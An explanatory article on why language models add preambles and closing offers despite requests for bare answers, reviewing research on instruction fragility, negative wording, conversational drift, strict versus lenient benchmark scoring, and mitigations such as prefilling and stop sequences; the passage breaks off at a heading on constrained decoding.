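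GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts but 78.4% on the sets of ten. An old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 61.6% to 27.9%. These drops exaggerate the effect of wording, partly because any imperfect model does worse when it has to succeed ten times. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass only 66% of the sets. Most of the variants also changed more than the wording. On the original prompt and the three variants that only reworded it, GPT-5 scored 90.4%.

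Some requirements were much more fragile than others. The table gives averages for six models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Requirement | Accuracy | All ten versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Put a title in double angle brackets | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| End with an exact phrase | 93.3% | 74.4% |
| Avoid certain words | 94.3% | 69.8% |
| Reply in JSON | 92.5% | 56.8% |

These rows show that a developer who has tested one wording of a JSON request can't assume that similar requests will work. None of them measures unwanted pleasantries, and one of the required endings is itself a closing offer, "Is there anything else I can help with?" All six models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

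### Unclear scope

A model may also apply an instruction more narrowly than the user meant it, and so include text the user wanted gone. "Just the answer" could mean no explanation or no other words at all. Someone who asks a baker for "just the bread" doesn't expect the baker to skip "good morning". A similar distinction underlies an example in OpenAI's Model Spec, in which "Respond with just the form" still permits "Sure!".

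TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* describes an editor's attempts to stop ChatGPT's closing offers. The editor first turned off the "Show follow up suggestions in chats" setting, then added "Do not ask follow-up questions" to the custom instructions, but neither worked. The offers stopped after the editor wrote "You should never end a response by asking a question" and opened a new chat.

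Unclear scope would explain this result. A "follow-up question" could mean one asking for more detail about the request, and "Want me to put all that information in a handy table?" is really an offer. The second instruction avoids the problem by specifying where the unwanted text appears and what form it takes. However, this was one person's informal trial, and other things changed too. "Never" is more emphatic than "do not", and the new chat contained no earlier replies ending in offers, which might have encouraged more of them. The successful instruction also doesn't cover some endings the editor had complained about, such as "Let me know if you want a version focused on themes like fate", which is not a question.

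A broader ban would close that gap but could remove useful text. A model told never to end with a question may fail to ask for a file it needs. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent, said the team had found instructions in its own system prompt that were right about 90% of the time and wrong for the rest. For example, an instruction to always check changes to a web page made little sense when the user wanted a quick text correction.

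Some experimental evidence suggests that stating an instruction's scope helps, though it does not concern pleasantries. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), language models played users with a particular trait, such as an attitude to risk, and the trait also influenced their answers to other questions. An instruction that stated where the trait applied and gave a default for other questions contained this influence in most of the informative cases, while a prohibition alone did so in few. Even the fuller instruction worked in only three of five cases on one multiple-choice task.

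Leaving the model to decide when an instruction applies can also reduce compliance. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested different ways of writing project rules for coding agents. Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0% of direct instructions but only 64.2% of conditional ones. In a program that never needs greetings, "Leave out greetings" may therefore be more reliable than the conditional "If the user wants only the answer, leave out greetings."

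### Telling a model what not to write

Developers often try to curb a model's habit by forbidding it. About 31% of the prompts in *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a collection taken from software code, contain at least one negative instruction. Some of these instructions target verbosity.

Anthropic advises developers to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do, for example by asking for flowing prose paragraphs to avoid markdown. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) gives similar advice because "Do not make the answer verbose" leaves the desired length undefined. But negative wording is hard to avoid entirely when the aim is to leave something out. The tutorial's alternative asks for three bullets of under twenty words each, then adds "No preamble. No summary." Anthropic's suggested wording for removing preambles also includes an instruction not to start with phrases like "Here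 is..." or "Based on...".

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, compared positive and negative versions of the same rule. They gave models 100 short tasks and asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The checking program counted every visible word, so a preamble could make an otherwise correct answer fail. The table shows the results for eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, where N is the required number of words.

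| Wording | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The best and worst wordings are both negative, so negation alone can't explain the differences. Zhan and colleagues then tried other positive wordings on nine of the models. "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 54.9% of the time, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" succeeded only 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 33.8% for the worst negative wording on the same models. The length of the sentence and the position of the number therefore seem to account for much of the apparent effect of negation.

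The researchers also asked for JSON with certain fields and no extra prose, which is much closer to a bare-answer request than a word limit is. Wording mattered there too, but its effect was in a different direction, so the best wording for a word limit may not be the best for bare JSON.

Results for coding agents give some support to Anthropic's advice to use direct instructions rather than prohibitions. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, prohibitions did significantly worse than direct instructions in two set-ups, one with Claude Sonnet 5 and one with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Doing so raised compliance for gpt-oss-120b, lowered it for Claude Sonnet 5 and made no significant difference for Claude Opus 5.

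Quoting a banned phrase might also backfire by making the model more likely to write it. Rana found some evidence of this in Qwen2.5-7B, where the ban raised the banned word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Increases were most common for words the model was already unlikely to use. In most failures, though, the ban lowered the probability, but not by enough. For words that started at 80% or more, the average reduction was 90 percentage points when the ban succeeded and 19 when it failed. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a failure as a case where the word remained likely enough to appear.

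Rana also looked inside the model to find out why bans failed. The model gave more weight to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this common explanation can't account for the difference. Failures and successes differed in the last few of the model's 28 layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation. When Rana replaced the results of these late layers with results from a run without the ban, the banned word became more likely in the cases where the ban had worked. Replacing the results of the early layers had no effect. This is good evidence about where the ban takes effect in one small model, but larger models may work differently.

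### Conflicting instructions

A system prompt can conflict with the user's request, and the model has to predict one reply from both. A shop's chatbot might have instructions to be warm and always offer more help, while a customer asks for only the opening hours. In the invented example, the shop's instructions might raise the log-odds of a closing offer by 2 and the customer's request might lower them by 4.5. The log-odds would then go from +1 to −1.5, making the chance of an offer 18%, compared with 2.9% without the shop's instructions. The effects of real instructions may not add up this neatly.

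Researchers have proposed training models to give the system prompt priority over the user. In the shop example, this could make the problem worse for the customer, because the instruction to make the offer is in the system prompt. A milder instruction to be friendly would be easier to reconcile with the customer's request, since a bare "9 to 5" isn't necessarily unfriendly. However, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites work that found such priority rankings unreliable, with models responding more to signs of authority or expertise than to the formal order.

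A system prompt can make a model worse at following a user's instructions even when the two don't conflict. Dong and colleagues gave models several system prompts, including three that described a persona, and repeated the test with reworded and altered prompts. Some personas lowered scores by up to 8.2%. One clearly hurt Qwen3 8B's performance but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B's. A system prompt that encouraged the models to follow instructions better did not help. The experiment shows that background instructions can affect whether a model follows a format, but not how often a request for friendliness overrides a request for brevity.

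A strongly worded system prompt can also cause trouble when the user wants something else. In Willison's interview, Thariq Shihipar said that the Claude Code team now uses fewer "do not do this" instructions because Claude responds to them very strongly, which leads to confusion if the user later asks for the opposite. In Rana's experiment, by contrast, the ban was often too weak. Shihipar was describing much more capable models, but he gave no figures.

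### Fading over a long conversation

A user may ask for bare answers at the start of a chat and find that the pleasantries have returned twenty messages later. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this fading in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." After each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and checked whether the reply still followed the system prompt. They ran 200 conversations of eight rounds each.

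Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its instructions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo drifted too. The Llama model also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could pick up only from the messages it received. This suggests that a model can copy the example of earlier text in a conversation, so a few replies that end with offers may make another offer more likely. That would help explain why the TechRadar editor succeeded in a new chat, though neither test shows this directly.

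One possible cause is attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In a smaller Llama 2 model, Li and colleagues found that the share of attention on the system prompt stayed fairly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They hypothesize that this drop makes the prompt's effect fade. Increasing attention on the system prompt helped the larger model keep following its instructions, which supports the hypothesis but doesn't rule out other causes.

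These models are very old now, and newer ones don't necessarily fade in the same way. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to measure how closely they kept to their usual assistant character. They drifted most often in conversations about philosophy or therapy and generally remained stable in conversations about coding, so length alone doesn't determine how far a model drifts. But the paper measured drift in character, and a model could stay in character while it stops following an instruction to leave out pleasantries. Staying in character might even make it more likely to offer help.

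Some claims about compliance fading over a conversation have much less evidence. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* traces the claim that compliance collapses between the 5th and 20th turns to an informal blog post that offered it only as an illustration.

### Uncertainty about the answer

Models may also write more when they are unsure of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this "verbosity compensation" and compare it to the way people hesitate. They tested 14 models on questions about research papers, stories and other subjects, with reference answers of at most three words. They told the models to "generate as concisely as possible, use a single phrase if possible", and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose.

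Every model gave some verbose replies on every set of questions. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate, at 13.6% of replies, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro at 18.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 26.5% and GPT-4o at 29.4%. The rate also depended heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave verbose replies to 15% of general-knowledge and reasoning questions, but to 50.4% of questions about books and film scripts.

The verbose replies were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the reference answer's wording appeared in each reply. This method should favour longer replies, but the verbose ones still scored about 12 percentage points lower on average. On questions about research papers, concise replies averaged 62.8% and verbose ones 42.4%. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku's verbose replies on one set of long documents, which scored about 9 points higher than its concise ones.

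To test the link with uncertainty, the researchers measured how confidently the open models predicted their own words and, for a closed model, how much its answers to the same question varied. In the four models they examined, uncertainty was higher for longer replies. They suggest that when a model is unsure, no informative first word is clearly the most likely, so it starts with a safer one, perhaps by repeating the question. Such an opening usually isn't a complete answer, so the model has to keep writing.

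This plausibly explains why a request for a bare answer works on easy questions and fails on hard ones, but the evidence is a correlation. A hard question could make a model both wordier and less accurate without its uncertainty causing the extra words. The researchers did not change a model's uncertainty while keeping the question the same.

It is also unclear whether uncertainty produces filler. Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of verbose replies that were not fully correct into five types: vague answers, repetition of the question, lists of possible answers, extra detail and unnecessary formatting. One model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, though the correct answer was bunny costumes. Listing several animals improves the chance of including the right one, but adding "Let me know if you need anything else!" does not, so there is less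 reason to expect that kind of filler when a model is unsure.

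## How strict scoring turns a polite phrase into a failure

Researchers usually score test replies with a program, because reading thousands of them would take too long. Strict scoring checks each reply exactly as the model wrote it, so a right answer followed by a pleasantry may get the same zero as a wrong answer. Lenient scoring first removes or ignores the text around the answer. The choice between them can change a model's score by tens of percentage points.

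### Exact match and word overlap

Two common measures for short answers appear in *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Exact match gives a reply 1 if it is the same as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for the words that the two have in common:

precision = shared words / words in the reply

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

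F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Scoring programs usually ignore capital letters too.

The reference answer to the Canberra question is one word. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has five words once the program drops "The", and one of them matches. Precision is therefore 1/5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.33. The closing offer adds eight more words, which lowers precision to 1/13 and F1 to 0.14. The table includes two wrong replies for comparison.

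| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. Let me know if you need anything else! | 0 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Sydney, not Canberra. | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra." gets a higher F1 than either of the correct sentences because it is shorter. Exact match accepts `**Canberra**` because it strips the asterisks as punctuation, but it rejects "Sure! Canberra."

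Both measures suited systems that answered by copying a phrase from an article, but even people lost marks. *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's and reported an exact match of 77.0% and an F1 of 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person wrote "movement of the monsoon trough" and another wrote "monsoon trough".

Strict scoring rejects far more correct answers from chat models. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues (2023) gave four models questions and relevant passages, then had people judge 1,200 of the replies. The judges accepted 961 replies as correct, but only 22% of those passed exact match, and only 39% had an F1 of 0.5 or more. Exact match accepted only one of the 239 wrong replies.

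The researchers then examined 448 replies that people had accepted but that had an F1 of 0.3 or less. In about 61% of them, the model's answer was more elaborate than the reference. For example, the reference answer to "Where are One Direction from?" is "London, England". A reply of "One Direction are from London, England" gets 0 on exact match and 0.5 on F1. This category covers any elaboration, so it doesn't show how much of the extra text was filler. The models also hadn't broken any instructions, because the prompt only asked them to answer the question using the passages.

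Recall, which doesn't penalise extra words, averaged 0.85 for correct replies and 0.23 for wrong ones. It agreed with the human judges better than any other word-matching measure in the study, although using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to judge the replies gave even closer agreement. Switching from exact match to recall also changed the ranking of the systems. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the two systems with the lowest exact-match scores had the highest recall.

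| System | Exact match | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Alpaca | 8.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 59.3% |

FiD is a small system trained specifically to produce this kind of short answer. Llama 2 came last on exact match, with 0.6%, and first on recall. The gaps in recall are small, and a longer reply has more chances to include the right words, so this doesn't prove that Llama 2 knew the most. But its exact-match score is clearly almost useless as a measure of what it knew.

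Mistakes in the extra text also don't lower recall. A reply that names Canberra and then says it has ten million people still scores 1. Adlakha and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the source supported the replies. When the models had the right passage, people judged that it fully supported 85.3% of the replies.

### How IFEval scores instructions

Exact match penalises extra text even when the user didn't ask for a bare answer. IFEval, which Dong and colleagues later extended, checks only whether a reply follows the instructions in the prompt. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a program can check, including word limits, banned words, a required language, a set number of bullet points and JSON output.

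To write the prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a task such as writing an essay. They used a language model to find illogical combinations and reword the prompts, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Some of the instructions rule out filler. One requires the model to finish with an exact phrase and write nothing after it, so a closing offer breaks it. Another requires the model to begin by repeating the request and then answer, so a preamble breaks it. A third requires the entire output to be JSON, which rules out both.

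Most of the other instructions leave room for pleasantries. In one reply that the researchers present as a success, the model repeats the request, suggests funny names for a time zone and ends with "I hope you find these names amusing!" Another prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and allows up to 486 words for the answer. A high IFEval score is therefore only weak evidence that a model avoids filler. The program also doesn't check facts, so a reply that named the wrong builder could pass.

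Strict scoring in IFEval applies the check to the unaltered reply:

strict(reply, instruction) = 1 if the reply passes the check, otherwise 0

There are two ways to turn these results into an accuracy score. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction. Suppose the model follows two of the three instructions in one prompt and the only instruction in another. Instruction-level accuracy is then 3/4 and prompt-level accuracy is 1/2.

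Loose scoring, IFEval's form of lenient scoring, tries several versions of the reply:

loose(reply, instruction) = 1 if strict(version, instruction) = 1 for at least one version

The program can remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, delete the first line, and delete the last line. Each of these three changes can be on or off, which gives 2³ = 8 versions, including the original. Zhou and colleagues chose the deletions to skip openings like "Sure, here it is:" and endings like "Hope it helps."

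These changes work only when the filler is on its own line. If the checker requires the single word "Canberra", a reply with "Sure, here it is:" on one line and "Canberra" on the next passes under loose scoring. "Sure! Canberra." still fails, because deleting the line also deletes the answer.

The table shows the original results from 2023. PaLM 2 S is the small version of a Google model from that year.

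| Model | Prompts, strict | Prompts, loose | Instructions, strict | Instructions, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

Loose scoring made little difference. GPT-4 failed 125 prompts under strict scoring, and 13 of those passed under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S failed 308, of which 21 passed. About nine in ten failures remained after the program tried removing the outer lines and font marks. These counts are only a rough guide to how many failures filler caused, because the program couldn't remove a pleasantry from the middle of a line and may have passed some replies that should have failed.

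Loose scoring can pass a reply that breaks a word limit. Suppose a prompt allows at most 50 words and the model writes three lines of 20 words each. The full reply has 60 words and fails. Without its first line it has 40 and passes, even if that line was part of the answer. Removing the last line can also remove a banned word. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

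### Faults in the tests themselves

Some replies fail because the test is wrong. Dong and colleagues found faults in 49 of IFEval's 541 prompts (about 9%) and revised them before using the test. Of these, 29 asked for a reply in all capitals or all lowercase without mentioning English, but the checking program also required English.

Other faults were more serious. Five prompts contradicted the program, including one that required the letter "o" at least six times when the program accepted only fewer than six. Another six prompts were impossible to satisfy, such as one that required the model to repeat a request containing a comma while avoiding commas. These 11 faults alone would have limited a model that followed instructions perfectly to a strict prompt-level score of about 98%.

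Loose scoring could even pass the impossible comma prompt, because the program checks each instruction separately and can use a different version of the reply for each. Suppose the model repeats the request on the first line and then writes a story without commas. The original reply passes the repetition check and the version without its first line passes the comma check, so the reply gets credit for both instructions.

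Newer tests can have similar problems. *CCTU* (2026) tests how well models use tools under complex constraints. A language model wrote its checking programs, and people reviewed them. The reviewers found that the markdown check required a heading, a list and emphasised text, and they changed it to accept any one of the three. Another program was supposed to check only for JSON but also counted words, so a long reply could lose credit twice for the same fault.

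GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the corrected IFEval prompts in 2025, which means it failed about 22 of them. The best models of late 2026 probably do at least as well, which leaves little room for IFEval to distinguish between them. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench, which tests less familiar instructions with 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. Dong and colleagues describe it as evidence that models' skill with one set of constraints carries over poorly to others. This is a particular concern with IFEval because developers can also use checkers like IFEval's to reward models during training. Dong and colleagues did not test any model on IFBench, and they ran their tests before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so their results can't show how well current models do on it.

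### Multiple-choice questions and the first token

Multiple-choice tests seem to avoid the problem of extra text, because the answer is a single letter. However, researchers often don't let the model write a reply at all. They look at the probabilities for its first token and record whichever option letter has the highest:

choice = the letter among A, B, C and D with the highest P(letter | prompt)

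Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters as openings can go wrong if the model would normally start with "Sure". Suppose it gives "Sure" a probability of 97%, "C" 1% and "A" 0.5%. The program records C because C is more probable than A, even though the model would almost never start with either letter. Its full reply might have been "Sure! The answer is A."

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two methods disagree. They gave six chat models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and told the models to "only give a single letter".

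| Model | Methods disagreed | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scoring lowered every model's accuracy, by 7.4 points for Llama 2 13B but by less than one point for the Mistral models and Mixtral. Comparing Llama 2 with Mistral on these scores would therefore partly measure how the models tend to open their replies.

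Refusals also made the two methods disagree. On 414 questions from opinion surveys, the methods disagreed as much as 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B, which refused to answer up to about half of the questions. Refusals explained much of the disagreement, but a considerable share had other causes. The researchers did not count how many replies opened with a phrase like "Sure".

First-token scoring can also make a model seem more useful than it is. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers scored zero on that section. First-token scoring compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, so it still records a choice, which is sometimes right.

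On the survey questions, a prompt that told the model to start with a single letter produced less disagreement than a looser one for five of the six models, but did not eliminate it. Adding a sample that ended in "Answer: C" backfired with Llama 2 70B, making C its most likely letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter.

The written answers were also more consistent. When the researchers shuffled the options, five of the six models changed their written choice less than their first-token choice. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the question, except for a Mistral model whose first token matched its written answer. For that model, both methods were about equally robust.

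These models are all old, and the gap may be larger or smaller for newer ones. The problem remains whenever a model writes something before its answer, including visible reasoning.

### Extracting an answer from a longer reply

To score a written reply, a program has to work out which option the model chose. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 survey replies by hand and compared several ways of doing this. Matching strings of text gave the right label for only 55% of the replies. A small Mistral model was right for 35% with no examples in its prompt and 72% with four. It reached 96% after training on 80 labelled replies and 99% after training on 1,000. A poor extraction program can therefore cause more errors than the filler it was meant to handle.

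EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness reports two scores for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose reference solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. The "strict-match" score is based on the number after the hash signs, and the "flexible-extract" score is based on the last number in the reply. If the correct answer is 18 and a model writes "The answer is 18." without the hash signs, it fails the first and passes the second. A large gap between the scores suggests that the model can do the maths but isn't using the expected format.

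The "strict-match" method ignores most filler. A reply that contains `#### 18` followed by "Let me know if you need anything else!" still passes. Some closing offers cause errors in the flexible method, which can then give a lower score than the strict one. If the correct answer is 18 and the model ends with "Let me know if you'd like the cost for 3 people!", the program extracts 3 and marks the reply wrong.

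### GPT-4's code and the added fences

The best-known dispute over strict scoring concerned code fences. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked each version for programs, told it to return "the code only", and submitted the output unedited to LeetCode, a website that tests submitted code. The share of replies that the site accepted, which they called "directly executable", fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

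The June version of ChatGPT added marks before and after its code, which the researchers call triple quotes, and these stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version, even though some journalists were asking in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Of every 100 June replies, about 70 contained a working program, and 60 of those failed only because of the marks.

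Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time* that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost ability. They also criticised the researchers for checking only whether the code would run. The current version of the paper contradicts that criticism, because LeetCode accepts a program only if it passes the tests. The 70% figure still supports their main argument.

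In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability out of the model. They used the case to ask, more generally, whether a test result shows something about the model or is an artefact of the prompt. Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

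The fall to 10% was still a real failure, because the prompt asked for only the code and the March version had returned it that way. A company that ran GPT-4's output directly would have seen most of its working programs break after switching to the June version, while one whose software already removed code fences would have seen an improvement. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at following this formatting instruction, but it doesn't support the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

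### Which score to use

The right scoring method depends on how the reply will be used. If a test checks whether a model knows the capital of Australia, a closing offer of help is irrelevant and strict scoring gives a misleading result. If the reply goes straight into a spreadsheet column of city names, the offer is an error that lenient scoring would miss.

Developers can settle many cases by processing the test replies exactly as their own software will. If the software deletes code fences, the test should delete them too. If the software leaves them in, deleting them before scoring will make the score too high.

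It is reasonable to treat strict scoring as a measure of ability when the prompt contains a simple formatting instruction, as it did in the GPT-4 experiment, because a capable model should be able to follow it. The questions that Adlakha and colleagues used had no such instruction, so the models had no indication that the answer should be two words long.

Strict scoring is also simple. Anyone can see why "Sure! Canberra." differs from "Canberra", whereas each rule for ignoring text can introduce its own errors. But a simple score can still measure the wrong thing, and reporting both scores takes almost no extra work once the model has written its replies.

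### Finding the cause of a low score

Suppose a developer asks a model 200 questions, requesting only the answer each time, and 124 replies (62%) pass strict scoring. Before attributing the failures to missing knowledge, the developer can score the same replies leniently. If 182 (91%) now pass, 58 replies probably contain the right answer with something added. The other 18 may be wrong, or the scoring program may have failed to find the answer in them.

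The developer should read all 18, and at least a sample of the 58 to see what the model added. Code fences, closing offers and explanations all lower the strict score in the same way, but they may need different fixes. Reading the replies will also show any that passed by mistake, such as "Sydney, not Canberra."

The next step is to reword the request more clearly. If the strict score then rises from 62% to 95% while the lenient score stays near 91%, something is wrong with the scoring, because a bare correct answer should pass both. If the strict score rises to 90% and the lenient score stays the same, the original wording was probably the problem. If both scores change a lot, the new wording has also affected the answers themselves.

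Testing one alternative wording is not enough. In a small experiment, Dong and colleagues turned 48 IFEval prompts into templates and tried length limits from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make Qwen3 8B fail many prompts that it had passed. Since 610 words is the easier limit to meet, a harder requirement can't explain the failures.

The developer should also run each prompt several times, because a single success may be luck. Rewording a prompt reveals different failures than repeating it. The table shows how three models did on IFEval in a single run, in ten runs of the same prompt, and on the original prompt plus nine variants. In the last two columns, a model gets credit only if all ten replies pass.

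| Model | Single run | Same prompt ten times | Ten versions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |

Many of the variants changed more than the wording, but a developer who only repeated the original prompts would have missed many of the failures.

Even a test with no failures leaves some doubt about the true failure rate. If each reply independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 200 replies without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 1.5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 replies without a failure. These should come from many different questions, because failures tend to cluster on particular prompts, and repeating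 the Canberra question 3,000 times would show only that the model can answer that question.

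## Ways to get only the answer, and their costs

Developers who want only the answer can improve the prompt, control how the reply starts or ends, block unwanted tokens as the model writes, or delete the extra text afterwards. The table shows how each method affects the two most familiar kinds of filler.

| Method | Preamble | Closing offer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Less likely | Less likely |
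| Prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply) | Skipped | Still possible |
| Stop sequence (a piece of text that ends the reply) | Still possible | Cut off, if the stop sequence comes before it |
| Constrained decoding (blocking tokens that break a format) | Blocked, except inside free-text fields | Blocked, except inside free-text fields |
| Stripping (deleting text afterwards) | Removed, if the program recognises it | Removed, if the program recognises it |

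### Instructions, examples and verbosity settings

An instruction works with any chat model and needs no extra software, but it only makes filler less likely. According to Anthropic's *Increase output consistency*, examples of the desired output work better than abstract instructions. For the Canberra question, a developer could include two or three questions about other countries, each followed only by the name of a city. To control length, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* similarly recommends examples of suitably concise replies over examples of bad ones or a list of things to avoid.

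Anthropic gives no figures in either guide, and Poddar and colleagues found that ten sample answers barely shortened the replies of older models, so it makes sense to use examples together with an instruction. A model can also copy features of the examples that the developer hadn't noticed. If the examples come from old chat logs and all end with an offer of help, the new replies probably will too.

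According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 follows instructions literally and does not extend an instruction about one item to others. A developer who asks it to leave out the greeting may therefore still get a closing offer of help. Literal instruction following can also remove useful content. When asked to report only serious problems in a code review, the model may find a bug but classify it as too minor to include. Anthropic suggests asking for every finding with an estimate of its severity, then filtering the list in a separate step.

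Some models have a length setting, such as `text.verbosity` on OpenAI's models, which developers can set to "low". OpenAI expects this to shorten GPT-5.5's replies proportionally more than GPT-5.4's. The setting controls length in general, so the model may still reply with a short sentence instead of just "Canberra". Shorter replies may also leave things out. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it warned that the model was sometimes too concise to answer completely.

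### Prefilling and stop sequences

With prefilling, the developer writes the start of the assistant's turn and the model continues it. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an Anthropic guide from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommends starting the reply with `{` to get JSON without a preamble. For the Canberra question, a developer could prefill `{"capital": "`, which makes the city's name by far the most natural continuation. The model returns only the continuation, so the developer's program has to add the prefilled text back before parsing the result.

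Prefilling can change the answer as well as its format. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the prefilled text already chooses green, so Claude only has to supply a reason. An opening like `{"capital": "` makes the model answer before it can work through a harder question or point out a mistake in the question. Prefilling also has little effect on the end of the reply, so the model may still add an explanation after closing the JSON.

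Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept prefilled replies and return an error. Anthropic explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It now recommends asking for the format directly, having the model put its answer between XML tags such as `<answer>` and `</answer>`, or using structured outputs, its constrained decoding feature. For classification, a developer can define a tool whose input must be one of a fixed list of labels.

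Anthropic announced structured outputs in November 2025 and made them generally available on 4 February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). It released Opus 4.6 the same month, so developers had a replacement when they lost prefilling. In *Increase output consistency*, Anthropic still recommends prefilling to bypass "Claude's friendly preamble", although prefilling would cause an error on current models. Developers can still put assistant messages earlier in the conversation, for instance as examples, and people who run an open model on their own computers can prefill any text they like.

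A stop sequence is a piece of text that makes the software end the reply as soon as the model writes it. If the answer should fit on one line, a developer can use a line break as the stop sequence. The model writes "Canberra" and a line break, and the software ends the reply before the model can add an offer of help. But if the model first writes "Sure, here it is:" on a separate line, the program receives only the preamble.

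Combining a stop sequence with prefilling avoids that problem. If the developer prefills `{"capital": "` and sets the quotation mark as the stop sequence, the model returns only the city. This fails when the answer itself contains quotation marks. For example, the name Dwayne "The Rock" Johnson would be cut off after "Dwayne".

A limit on the number of tokens is cruder still, because it cuts the reply off even if the answer is unfinished. On models that reason before replying, the limit covers the reasoning too. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 5 can use nearly all the tokens on reasoning and leave a truncated answer.

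### Constrained decoding

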